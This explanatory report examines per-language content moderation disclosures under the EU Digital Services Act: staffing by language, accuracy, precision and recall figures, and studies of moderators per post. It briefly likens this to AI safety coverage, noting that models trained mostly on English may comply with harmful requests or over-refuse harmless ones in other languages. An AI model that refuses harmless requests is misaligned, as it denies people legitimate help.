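# What platform moderation disclosures by language reveal about AI safety coverage

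## How safety work depends on language, and what the Digital Services Act makes platforms report

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the law and the service's own rules, and removing, hiding or labelling posts that break them. Companies use human reviewers and software for this, and both depend on language. A reviewer who reads only Polish cannot judge a threat written in Maltese, and software trained mainly on English posts may overlook the threat or remove a harmless joke. Since 2023, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has required the largest online platforms to publish moderation figures for the official languages of the EU, including the number of moderators who know each language and the accuracy of the automated tools in it.

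AI developers face a similar problem, because the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a bomb or mishandling a conversation with a suicidal user may work in some languages and fail in others. The platform figures come from an early attempt to make companies disclose such differences publicly. How useful the figures are as a precedent for AI depends on what the law requires companies to count, and how.

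### Where language enters safety work

Language-level safety coverage is the extent to which each safety measure exists and works in a given language. Both matter because a company may employ forty people who read Romanian and still use a classifier (software that sorts posts into permitted and violating) that nobody has tested on Romanian text.

Platform moderation starts with written rules. If a company has not translated its hate speech policy into Slovak, or has translated it badly, Slovak users cannot tell what it forbids, and reviewers have to apply an English definition to words that have no English equivalent. Reporting also depends on language, because someone who sees a threat has to find the form, understand its categories and explain the problem. A company that offers the form only in English misses reports from people who cannot write English, and it may mistake the small number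 of complaints for a lack of problems.

Reports and automatic flags go to moderators, who review content for the company or one of its contractors. Moderators need to know the language well, since slurs, irony and coded political references change quickly and differ between regions. Classifiers are trained on posts that people have already labelled as permitted or violating, so a language with few labelled posts will usually have a weaker classifier. Users who appeal a removal write in their own language, and someone has to read what they write.

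Classifiers are trained on moderators' decisions, and successful appeals reveal mistakes by both moderators and software. A shortage of Slovak moderators therefore tends to weaken the Slovak classifier too, and makes its weakness harder to notice.

General-purpose models are AI models that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Safety work on these models depends on language at other stages. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and handle sensitive ones well. If nearly all the training examples are in English, the model may still comply with a harmful request in Zulu or refuse a harmless one, an error known as over-refusal. Developers can also run classifiers on the user's prompt and the model's answer, and these need labelled text in each language, just as a platform's classifiers do. Before release, human testers try to draw out harmful answers,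 mostly in the languages they know. After release, developers rely partly on users to report incidents, which again requires a form that the user can read and an employee who can read the report.

Incident reporting matters more for a chatbot than for a social network. Other users, journalists and researchers can see a threat on a public Facebook page and notice that the company left it up. A chatbot usually answers one person in private, and if that person does not complain, people outside the company may never learn of the failure.

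### Accuracy, precision and recall

The EU's reporting rules use three easily confused measures of how well automated moderation works. Suppose users publish 10,000 posts in one language, and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier flags 60 posts, of which 50 are violations and 10 are harmless. It misses the other 50 violations.

Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rules, here 50 out of 60, or 83%. Low precision means over-enforcement, where the company removes posts it should have left alone. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. Low recall means under-enforcement, because violations stay up unless someone finds them another way. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly. It got 50 violations and 9,890 harmless posts right, so its accuracy is 99.4%.

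That last figure is high even though the tool misses half of the violations, because harmless posts vastly outnumber violations and leaving a harmless post alone counts as a correct decision. A classifier that never flagged anything would still be 99% accurate in this example. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) shows the same pattern in real disclosures, listing an overall accuracy of 1.00 for Facebook beside a recall of 0.52.

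Comparing languages adds another difficulty. In a second language, violations might be ten times as common while the classifier behaves identically, again catching half of them and wrongly flagging about one harmless post in a thousand.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 1,000 |
| Violations flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 500 |
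| Harmless posts flagged | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 83% | 98% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |

The classifier scores lower on accuracy but higher on precision in language B only because the share of violating posts is different. It behaves the same way in both languages. Anyone comparing two languages on either measure therefore needs to know how common violations are in each.

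Recall does not have this problem, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. To calculate precision, a company can have people re-check a sample of the posts that its software flagged. To calculate recall, it must estimate how many violations the software missed, which requires people who read the language well to search through unflagged posts. A company with few such readers is likely to base its recall figure on a small sample or guesswork, so the languages with the fewest staff may also have the least reliable accuracy figures.

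### Which platforms report, and what Article 42(2) demands

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Under the law, an online platform is a service, such as a social network or online marketplace, that stores information supplied by users and spreads it to the public at their request. Article 33 sets the threshold for both groups at an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. A person can count as a user of a platform just by seeing content on it.

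A service above the size threshold takes on the duties only after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission normally relies on the company's own user figures but may use other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by failing to report. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses its designation.

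The list of reports in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, as well as the shops Amazon and Temu, the travel site Booking.com, Wikipedia and several pornography sites. WhatsApp Channels was added in August 2026. The list also includes Google Search and Bing, but search engines do not have to report the language figures.

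Every VLOP and VLOSE must publish a transparency report, a public account of its content moderation, at least every six months. Article 42(2) adds three items for VLOPs:

- **Staff.** Under point (a), the platform reports the human resources that it dedicates to moderating its EU service, for "each applicable official language of the Member States". This covers the people who handle users' notices of illegal content, notices from trusted flaggers (expert bodies whose notices get priority) and users' complaints about the platform's decisions.
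- **Expertise.** Under point (b), it reports the qualifications and linguistic expertise of those people, and the training and support that it gives them.
- **Accuracy.** Under point (c), it reports indicators of the accuracy of its automated moderation for each official language of the Member States.

The word "applicable" appears in point (a) but not in point (c). On a literal reading, a platform might argue that it needs no staffing figure for a language its service does not support, because that language is not "applicable". It would have a harder time justifying leaving out the accuracy figure.

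### How the common template counts

Article 42(2) does not set a method of counting, and for the first two years platforms chose their own formats. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a single form. The official text, spreadsheet and instructions are available through the Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Platforms had to collect data under the new rules from 1 July 2025, and they now report on each half of the year within two months of its end. The first reports in the common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

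Platforms must file a separate, machine-readable report for each service. The form has rows for the 24 official EU languages. For each language, a platform enters the number of moderators with sufficient expertise, the number of moderation measures taken solely by automated means, the number taken without automated means, and the accuracy, precision and recall of its automated tools. That makes six values per language and 144 in total.

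The European Commission defines "sufficient" expertise as at least level B2 in the "Understanding" category of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, a scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native mastery. This category covers listening and reading, so a moderator need not speak or write the language to that level. At B2, an upper-intermediate level, a learner can follow most television news and read articles on current affairs. That is probably not enough to reliably catch a regional slur or a sarcastic threat. Platforms assess their moderators' expertise themselves, and the instructions do not require them to test moderators or hire native speakers.

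Platforms report the total number of moderators in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the week count as one. The instructions state this unit for the total but do not repeat it for individual languages, so platforms could count working time in the total and people in the language figures.

A moderator who knows German, French and English counts once in the total and once under each of the three languages. A platform might have ten full-time moderators: four who know only German, three who know German, French and English, and three who know Polish and English. It would report seven moderators for German, six for English, three for French and three for Polish, which add up to 19. The Commission warns that the language figures need not match the total. The French figure shows only how many moderators could review French posts, and those three may spend nearly all their time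 on German.

The European Commission also has a rule for the many posts that mix languages. If an official order or a user's notice specifies a language, the platform uses that one. Otherwise it uses the predominant language of the content that breaks the rules. In the Commission's example, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if the spoken words break the rules, as English if the subtitles do, and as both if they do so equally. If only the images break the rules, the platform leaves the video out of the language-specific accuracy figures.

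The mixed-language rule covers content on which the platform has acted, so it offers no method for assigning a language to posts that stayed up, and recall depends on those posts. Platforms must also give accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This makes sense for precision but is puzzling for recall, since the violations that a classifier missed are by definition not among the removals. Platforms have to settle such questions themselves and describe their method in a free-text field of at most 5,000 characters. They must also use separate rows for different types of moderation system, so that a weak classifier's results are not hidden by averaging them with a strong one's.

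A platform leaves a row of the template blank if the requirement does not apply to it, and enters a zero if the requirement applies and the result is zero. A platform with no qualified reader of Maltese should therefore enter a zero rather than leave a gap that readers could take for missing data. A report counts as incomplete if the platform omits part of the template without a specific and objective reason.

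### What the template leaves out

Platforms break down their figures on moderators and automated tools by language. They report the rest of the moderation process only for the service as a whole or by type of content. The section on users' notices gives the number of notices and how long the platform took to act, and the section on complaints gives the number of decisions the platform reversed. If platforms reported reversals by language, a high rate in Hungarian, for example, would be one of the clearest signs of problems with Hungarian moderation. The template has no row for the quality of translated rules or for the languages of the reporting form.

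The most serious omission is the volume of content. Readers cannot judge whether 50 moderators are enough for Danish without knowing whether Danish users post a hundred thousand items a day or ten million, and the template does not require the number of posts in any language. Some platforms may not know this number. Trujillo and colleagues cite Snapchat's explanation that it does not generally track the language of content. Readers also cannot work out the volume from the moderation measures that platforms report by language. These show how often the platform acted, and a low number could mean little violating content or poor detection. They may also leave out some of the platform's actions, because when software detects a post and a human then removes it, the removal is neither solely automated nor made without automated means.

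User numbers are an imperfect substitute. Platforms must publish their monthly users for each Member State, but people in the same country may use different languages. Belgium, for example, has three official languages. Most people in Ireland post in English, so knowing the number of users there barely helps in estimating the need for moderators who read Irish, which has its own row in the template.

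Platforms also do not have to state how many items a moderator reviews in a shift, how long a review takes in each language or how many hours staff spend on that language. They report how many moderators they employ directly and how many work for contractors, but only as totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether a platform keeps its German reviewers in-house and leaves Latvian to a contractor. Platforms must give a measure of exposure, the share of all views that go to violating content, in free text, but they may give a single figure for the whole service. Without a figure for each language, a reader cannot make the correction needed in the example of languages A and B.

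The reporting template has no rows for languages outside the EU's 24 official ones. Article 42(2) refers to the official languages of the Member States, which is arguably a wider group, since Turkish is an official language of Cyprus and Luxembourgish is the national language of Luxembourg. The template omits both, along with Catalan and languages such as Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian that millions of EU residents speak. The duty to report staffing concerns the service that a platform offers in the Union, so it does not cover the moderation of Burmese or Amharic posts for users in Myanmar or Ethiopia. The European Commission encourages companies to break their figures down further than the template requires, so platforms may add any of these languages, or the number of posts in each, but they don't have to.

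## What platforms report for each language

Seventeen platforms and two search engines published their first reports under the DSA's strictest rules by the 6 November 2023 deadline. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group that studies online platforms and disinformation, compared six companies' language figures in *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*. English had the most moderators overall, followed by German and French. X and LinkedIn listed no moderators for Danish, and TikTok listed one or two each for Maltese and Irish.

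Finer comparisons are risky because the companies counted different things. Google, Meta and TikTok covered all 24 official EU languages. Google warned against adding up its figures, since the total might not match the number of separate people. For some services, it also had an "Unknown" category, which covered Catalan, Basque and Breton as well as posts in several languages. LinkedIn listed eleven languages and left out English, explaining that its website supported only 12 of the 24. Snapchat published an untitled chart of "language support" in 24 languages, 12 of them official in the EU, on a page that never mentioned content moderation. The people in the chart may review posts or answer customers' emails.

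DFRLab described X as perhaps the greatest outlier. X reported that all 2,294 people on its worldwide moderation team were proficient in English. It listed 81 people for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian, according to the news site Daily Dot. Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) adds 41 for Portuguese. X's table covered 13 languages, including Arabic and Hebrew, but omitted others, such as Greek and Swedish. Because the team moderated posts from around the world, the 41 Portuguese speakers may have spent most of their time on posts from Brazil.

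### X's smaller team and the Commission's request

X's second report, published in spring 2024, listed 1,849 moderators in total, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. That was 19% fewer than six months earlier. X had also dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, according to Euronews (2024), which left seven official EU languages.

The European Commission responded on 8 May by demanding details and internal documents from X, citing the smaller team and the fall from 11 EU languages to 7 (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). It also asked how X had assessed the risks of its generative AI tools. X had until 17 May to answer the questions on moderation resources and generative AI, and until 27 May to answer the rest. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete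 or misleading answer. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the demand as a formal decision and then impose penalty payments for each period of delay.

X's representative told Euronews that the cuts followed a lengthy assessment, that X had hired more people for its threat disruption team, and that automated tools were more effective than people. X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024) provides little evidence for judging that last claim. Users won 17% of their appeals against automated decisions and 9% of those against manual ones. But they appealed against only 1.5% of automated decisions and 7.2% of manual ones, so X reversed a smaller share of all automated decisions (about 0.26%, against 0.67%). Most of the automated decisions were suspensions for spam and platform manipulation, which do not require knowledge of Polish. X gave none of these rates by language, so readers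 could not check whether software had made up for the missing Polish or Croatian reviewers.

On 31 May 2024, two weeks after the first deadline, X changed the figures in its published report. It lowered the total to 1,726, a fall of 25% since 2023 instead of 19%. The new language table listed two people for Bulgarian and one each for Latvian and Polish, three of the languages that X had supposedly dropped, while Dutch now had zero. Nine EU languages therefore had at least one moderator. X dated the changes but did not explain them. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Commission's questions led X to recheck its numbers.

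X changed its way of counting as well, which makes its reports hard to compare with each other:

| Language | Late 2023 | April 2024, corrected | April–September 2024, primary language | April–September 2024, secondary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 1,535 | 1,117 | not listed |
| German | 81 | 59 | 69 | 71 |
| French | 52 | 52 | 67 | 74 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 16 | 5 | 22 |
| Spanish | 20 | 29 | 15 | 41 |
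| Italian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dutch | 1 | 0 | not listed | not listed |
| Whole team | 2,294 | 1,726 | 1,275 | |

In 2023 the English figure equalled the whole team. In the corrected table of April 2024, the rows for all languages add up to exactly 1,726, the size of the team, so X must have counted each person once, under a "primary language". The English figure fell by 759, but the team shrank by only 568. The other 191 people were listed under German, French, Arabic and other languages. If they also knew English, as the whole team supposedly did in 2023, they left the English row only because X changed how it counted.

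X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024 lists primary and secondary languages in separate tables. Portuguese fell from 41 people to 5 in the primary table, but the secondary table has 22 more entries for it, so the primary table alone may overstate the drop. X notes that the secondary figures are "not separate or distinct" from the primary ones. The 74 people listed for French in the secondary table could include the 67 in the primary table, or they could be people whose primary language is English. The total number of French readers could therefore be anything from 74 to 141. The primary table covers 7 EU languages, and the two tables together cover 12. X's table of the team's years of experience adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated total.

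The team has since grown slightly. Social Media Today gives a figure of 1,352, apparently from X's report of October 2025.

The Commission's request did not establish that X had broken the law. The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators for any language, so the Commission would probably have to show that the cuts left X unable to carry out its other duties, such as reducing the risks from illegal content. The request was part of formal proceedings that had been running since December 2023, and the Commission opened a new formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Still, the episode shows a regulator using the language figures. Using figures that X later replaced, the Commission compared two of the company's reports, saw that four languages had disappeared, and demanded an explanation within nine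 days.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

The other large platforms reported more people and more languages. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which brings together organisations that monitor online hate, copied out their figures from reports of late 2024 and early 2025 in its *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*. This is a selection:

| Language | Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | TikTok | YouTube |
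|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 |
| French | 630 | 509 | 276 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 |
| Danish | 39 | 15 | 19 |
| Slovenian | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Maltese | 1 | not listed | not listed |

Spanish and Portuguese reviewers make up two thirds of the reviewers in Meta's table. INACH points out that these languages have many speakers outside the EU, whose posts the reviewers also handle. By contrast, Meta had fewer reviewers for Latvian, Estonian and Slovenian combined than TikTok had for Latvian alone.

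The oddest figure is Meta's count of 212 reviewers for English, half its count for Italian. Meta surely employs more than 212 reviewers who can read English, but the figure makes sense if it counted people by the language they were assigned to. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) does describe dedicated teams for content that needs review in a specific language. The common template instead counts moderators once for each language they know. Trujillo and colleagues, who audited the first reports in this format, found that Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English and added that 4% of them work only in English. The English figure therefore jumped from 212 to the size of the whole team, which could have happened without any hiring. The older figure was arguably more useful for judging whether English posts get enough attention.

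YouTube's largest group of moderators is not assigned to any language. In 2023 YouTube was the only Google service examined by DFRLab that gave no figure for these "Agnostic" reviewers, but a year later it listed 5,747. INACH relays YouTube's explanation that they mostly review content that requires no language skills, such as pornographic images. They also handle some cases in which YouTube cannot identify the language. Those cases might well include posts that mix languages or are in languages that YouTube's software recognises badly, where a moderator who reads the right language would be most valuable. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported 6,024 agnostic moderators for the second half of 2025 but did not explain the category this time. It also left out the total for its language moderators, so readers cannot tell how many people appear under more than one language.

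TikTok's new file uses country codes for 7 of the 24 languages where the template asks for language codes, such as "ie" for Ireland instead of "ga" for Irish. Trujillo and colleagues worked out what TikTok meant from the other entries, but a program reading the file would find no Irish-language moderators. X made a more obvious error by reporting slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

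### Accuracy figures before the common format

Before it had to use the common template, Meta measured accuracy by what it calls the automation overturn rate, the percentage of automatically removed content that it later restored. For Facebook in the first half of 2025, it published this rate for all 24 official languages:

| Lowest rates | | Highest rates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% | Maltese | 24.7% |
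| Romanian | 6.0% | Italian | 23.1% |
| Irish | 6.3% | Spanish | 20.6% |
| Estonian | 6.4% | Dutch | 20.3% |

English was in between at 10.7%. The overturn rate in Maltese was four times the rate in Slovenian, which could mean that a larger share of the software's removals were wrong in Maltese. It could also mean that Slovenian users complain less often or that Slovenian reviewers are stricter, because posts usually return only when the people who wrote them complain and a reviewer agrees. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and calls the rate a rough indicator. It also does not give the number of automatic removals in each language, so the Maltese rate might come from a few dozen posts. The rate covers only posts that Facebook took down, so software that missed every threat in Slovenian could still have a low overturn rate.

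Meta's overall rate, 4.1%, is lower than the rate for any single language. These figures can both be correct, because the overall rate also covers Instagram, and perhaps content without any identifiable language, such as images, where the software may do better. Even so, the 4.1% alone would give readers too favourable an impression of how Facebook's software handles text.

For April to September 2024, X, unlike Meta, published the share of its decisions that users appealed and the share of those appeals that succeeded. It broke both down by language, type of violation, and whether software or a human moderator made the decision. The common template does not include this breakdown. The rates are often based on too few cases to be useful, and many success rates are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Some appeal rates are above 100%, and one is 1,304.6%, perhaps because users appealed against older decisions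 or appealed more than once.

X left a cell in its tables blank when it had taken no action. The filled cells show that its moderators removed posts for violent speech in 19 official EU languages, but its staff tables listed people proficient in only 12. Moderators therefore removed posts in at least seven languages in which X listed no proficient staff. They may have used machine translation or recognised violations from images, but X does not explain how they did it.

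### The first reports in the common format

The common template was meant to end these differences. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports to use it, covering the second half of 2025, from the eight social media platforms the Commission originally designated. Only Facebook and Instagram provided accuracy, precision and recall for all 24 languages, while X provided them for 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead. Pinterest provided neither breakdown, most likely because its content is mainly visual.

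The audit by Trujillo and colleagues is inconsistent about LinkedIn. They count it among the platforms that reported by language, with 22 languages covered, but elsewhere criticise it for reporting by country. The first account is probably right, since it includes the number of languages and LinkedIn's remark that its interface supports only 15 of them.

Snapchat used countries as a stand-in for languages because it does not generally track the language of content. A company that does not track language cannot report how well its software handles each one, and may not know itself. Country figures are a poor replacement because they can combine results for several languages. An average for Finland, for example, would mostly reflect how the software handles Finnish and could hide poor results for the country's Swedish speakers.

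Such gaps are part of a wider pattern. KPMG (2026) compared the independent audits that the DSA requires of large platforms and found that results were improving but that transparency reporting remained a difficulty. Companies also revise published reports. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, released its report on 27 February 2026 and replaced it with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April. Snap kept the first version available, but the European Commission notes that not all services keep their old reports online, so anyone tracking a language over several years should save each report when it appears. In August, services including X, YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat published a second round of harmonised reports, covering the first half of 2026.

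### What YouTube's recall figure would mean

For posts and videos by users, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015, meaning that its software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996.

Suppose that all three figures for user content describe the same million items, V of which are violations. The software catches 0.0015 × V violations and misses 0.9985 × V. A precision of 0.8635 means that for every 100 violations it flags, it also flags about 16 harmless items, or roughly 0.0002 × V in total. An accuracy of 0.9892 means 10,800 wrong decisions in a million. Every wrong decision is either a missed violation or a flagged harmless item, so the two add up to 0.9987 × V, which must equal 10,800.

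V is therefore about 10,800. The software catches about 16 of these violations, misses the rest, and wrongly flags two or three harmless items. If YouTube switched it off, the number of wrong decisions per million would rise by only about 14, and accuracy would still round to 0.9892.

This is an illustration, and YouTube's moderation is almost certainly not that bad. Google may have measured the three values on different sets of content. It may have counted only the violations that software removed without human involvement, as a share of all violations found by any means. Someone may have entered the share of violations missed instead of the share caught, in which case the true recall would be 0.9985, close to the figure for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues give no explanation from Google and conclude only that the contrast with advertisements raises questions about how to interpret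 the figures.

The same arithmetic can test the other platforms' figures. If accuracy, precision and recall describe one set of items, they also determine what share of those items broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Applied to the overall values that Trujillo and colleagues collected, the formula gives these results:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
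|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | about 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
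| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

It is unlikely that 96% of the videos on TikTok break its rules. If TikTok used one set for all three measures, that set must have consisted mostly of violations, perhaps because it was drawn from videos that the software had flagged or users had reported. A recall of 0.938 on such a set is weak evidence of how well the software finds violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set closer to ordinary posts, where missed violations are much harder to find. Its recall of 0.52 would put it near the bottom of a ranking by recall, but this may reflect a stricter test rather than worse software.

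Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, the software would be wrong about at most 11% of items, even if every item were a violation, but an accuracy of 0.84 means it was wrong about 16%. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries or used a separate sample for each measure.

Meta reported an overturn rate of 4.1% for the first half of 2025, which would correspond to a precision of about 0.96 if Meta restored every wrongly removed post and no others. For the second half of the year, Facebook reported a precision of 0.96. This may be a coincidence, or Meta may have reported its old measure under a new name. If it did, Facebook's precision figure still depends on how readily users complain in every language.

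These are overall values, but each platform presumably measured accuracy the same way for every language or country. A difference between two languages on one platform may therefore be informative if the platform drew both samples the same way. Comparing platforms in the same language reveals very little. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each file before publication. This would catch TikTok's country codes and X's surplus of English readers, and could also catch a set of values like Snapchat's. It could not show whether YouTube's recall is a typing error or a real result.

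### Why the database of decisions does not fill the gap

A second source of data under the DSA could in principle make up for some of this. Whenever a platform restricts a post or an account, it has to send a statement of reasons to the Commission's public Transparency Database. The eight platforms in the audit sent 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. If each statement included the language of the content, researchers could count removals in Slovak or Maltese themselves and see how many were fully automated.

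The database has a field for language, but platforms may leave it empty. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of how platforms use the database, says one of the DSA's blind spots is that platforms don't have to report the language of moderated content. Earlier research reviewed by Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms make little use of the optional fields in general.

Making the language field compulsory would help more for some platforms than others. Facebook reported 172 million measures taken on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, which roughly matches the 184 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such measures for user content, but the database has only 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database has none of them because X submits statements only about illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish why the figures differ, though the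 companies may interpret the rules differently. Until X and YouTube submit the missing statements, researchers would learn almost nothing from a compulsory language field about how either company enforces its own rules.

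## Moderator numbers compared with language use and results

Platforms do not publish how much content they carry in each language, so comparing moderator numbers fairly requires estimating it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) does this for X and YouTube. Tonneau also led an audit of how much hate speech Twitter removed in eight languages before it became X. Together, the two studies give a rough idea of whether languages with more moderators get better moderation.

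### Estimating moderators per post

*Language Disparities* uses moderator counts from the DSA reports of YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. It averages each platform's counts across its reports and enters a zero for any official EU language the platform did not list.

To measure the volume of content on X, they used TwitterDay, a copy of all 375 million public tweets from one 24-hour period in September 2022. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They had no such data for the other four platforms, so they could calculate moderators per post only for X and YouTube.

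To sort the content by language, the researchers ran fastText, a program that estimates a text's language and gives a confidence score. Such programs easily mislabel short posts full of slang and names, and the errors matter most for small languages. If the software mislabeled 0.1% of 50 million daily English tweets as Bulgarian, it would add 50,000 false Bulgarian tweets a day, possibly more than the real number. The researchers therefore had native speakers label some of the content and corrected the scores with a method called isotonic regression. If native speakers find that only 60% of the posts with a score of 0.8 are in Bulgarian, the method changes 0.8 to 0.6. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right.

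The last step compares each language with English:

relative allocation = (moderators ÷ posts in the language) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English posts)

A value of 50% means that a language gets half as many moderators per post as English. To estimate how much chance might have affected the results, the researchers resampled their data 1,000 times, with replacement, and repeated the calculation each time. The spread of the 1,000 results gives a confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the companies' counts or changes in language use since 2022. Chance matters more for YouTube, because a language used in one video in a thousand would appear only about 26 times in the sample.

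### Large gaps on X, smaller ones on YouTube

*Language Disparities* reports that about 16 million EU users of X, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat had no moderator for their national language. These groups made up 14%, 16% and 7% of each platform's EU users, respectively, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*.

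The 16 million are people in countries whose national language has no moderator. Many of them also post in English or another language, and the uncovered languages make up an average of 31% of tweets in these countries. The 16 million figure therefore overstates how many people write only in a language that nobody at X can read. It also leaves out some people, such as a Greek speaker living in Germany. The researchers found that Greek, Czech and Romanian were among the languages with a translated interface but no dedicated moderators. A company that offers its service in Greek would struggle to argue that Greek is not an "applicable" language under Article 42(2).

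Among languages that had moderators, staffing on X differed greatly. Relative to the number of posts, Portuguese had about 9% as many moderators as English, and Spanish and Arabic each had about 7%. The Media Leader reports 27 moderators per million daily posts for English, which implies between two and three for Portuguese and about two each for Spanish and Arabic. English is only a baseline for comparison, and the researchers stress that even 27 per million may be too few.

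YouTube gave most EU languages more moderators per video than English, with Spanish and Portuguese as exceptions. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South averaged about 55% of English's allocation. Google's reports mostly cover official EU languages, so that average probably describes Spanish and Portuguese and provides little evidence about Arabic, and even less about Hindi or Swahili.

Only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per tweet than English on X. Bulgarian and Italian had about as many moderators as each other, one or two people each, but Italian had 78 times as many tweets. To match Bulgarian's ratio of moderators to tweets, X would have needed 78 Italian moderators for each Bulgarian one, which is not unrealistic given that it listed 81 people for German in 2023.

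Bulgarian users were not necessarily well protected, however. In a small language, a single moderator can produce a high ratio, but one person can't be on duty all the time. The Media Leader also reports 92,000 Bulgarian tweets a day for a single moderator, or about 11 moderators per million tweets. That is well below the English level of 27, although the study ranks Bulgarian above English. Either one of these figures is wrong or the researchers measured them differently. The comparison with Italian doesn't depend on the 92,000 figure.

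### Dividing by users instead

*Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), a study by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a unit of the Danish culture agency, compares the moderator numbers in eight platforms' spring 2024 reports with the user numbers that platforms publish. TikTok had one Danish-speaking moderator for every 52,000 users in Denmark, and YouTube had one for every 289,000. Meta had six for Facebook and Instagram together, which is one for every 733,000 Facebook users before counting Instagram's 3.8 million accounts. Meta had seven times as many moderators for Swedish.

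LinkedIn and TikTok each had 1.4 million users in Denmark, but TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators and LinkedIn had none. LinkedIn's users may post much less, which user numbers don't measure. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy also found that YouTube counted as a moderator anyone who had reviewed at least ten videos in six months.

Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez (2026), in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, calculated moderators per million users from the first DSA reports. TikTok had the most, at about 42, while X had 12, Meta 5, YouTube 4 and Pinterest 1. Lithuanian, Greek and Estonian had the lowest average ratios across platforms.

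Some of Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez's language figures need caution. They give LinkedIn a ratio of zero for English, but LinkedIn had left English out of its first report. They give YouTube 61 Latvian-language moderators per million users, which would mean up to about a hundred people in a country of fewer than two million. YouTube listed seven a few months later, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. Their average for English is 298 per million, apparently because they divided English-language staff by the users of a small country such as Ireland. They conclude that user numbers are a poor guide to workload, because some users post constantly and others only watch.

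### Whether staffing predicts results

None of these ratios shows whether more staff leads to better moderation, and the companies' reports rarely help answer that question. INACH notes, for example, that X's report doesn't meaningfully link the hate speech notices it received to the items it removed. Anyone measuring moderation quality from outside the companies has to start with the posts.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew 540,000 tweets from the TwitterDay data. For each of eight languages, they took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted toward tweets that quickly attracted likes, replies and shares. They did the same for English-speaking users in the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's own hate speech policy. Five months later, the researchers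 checked which tweets were still online.

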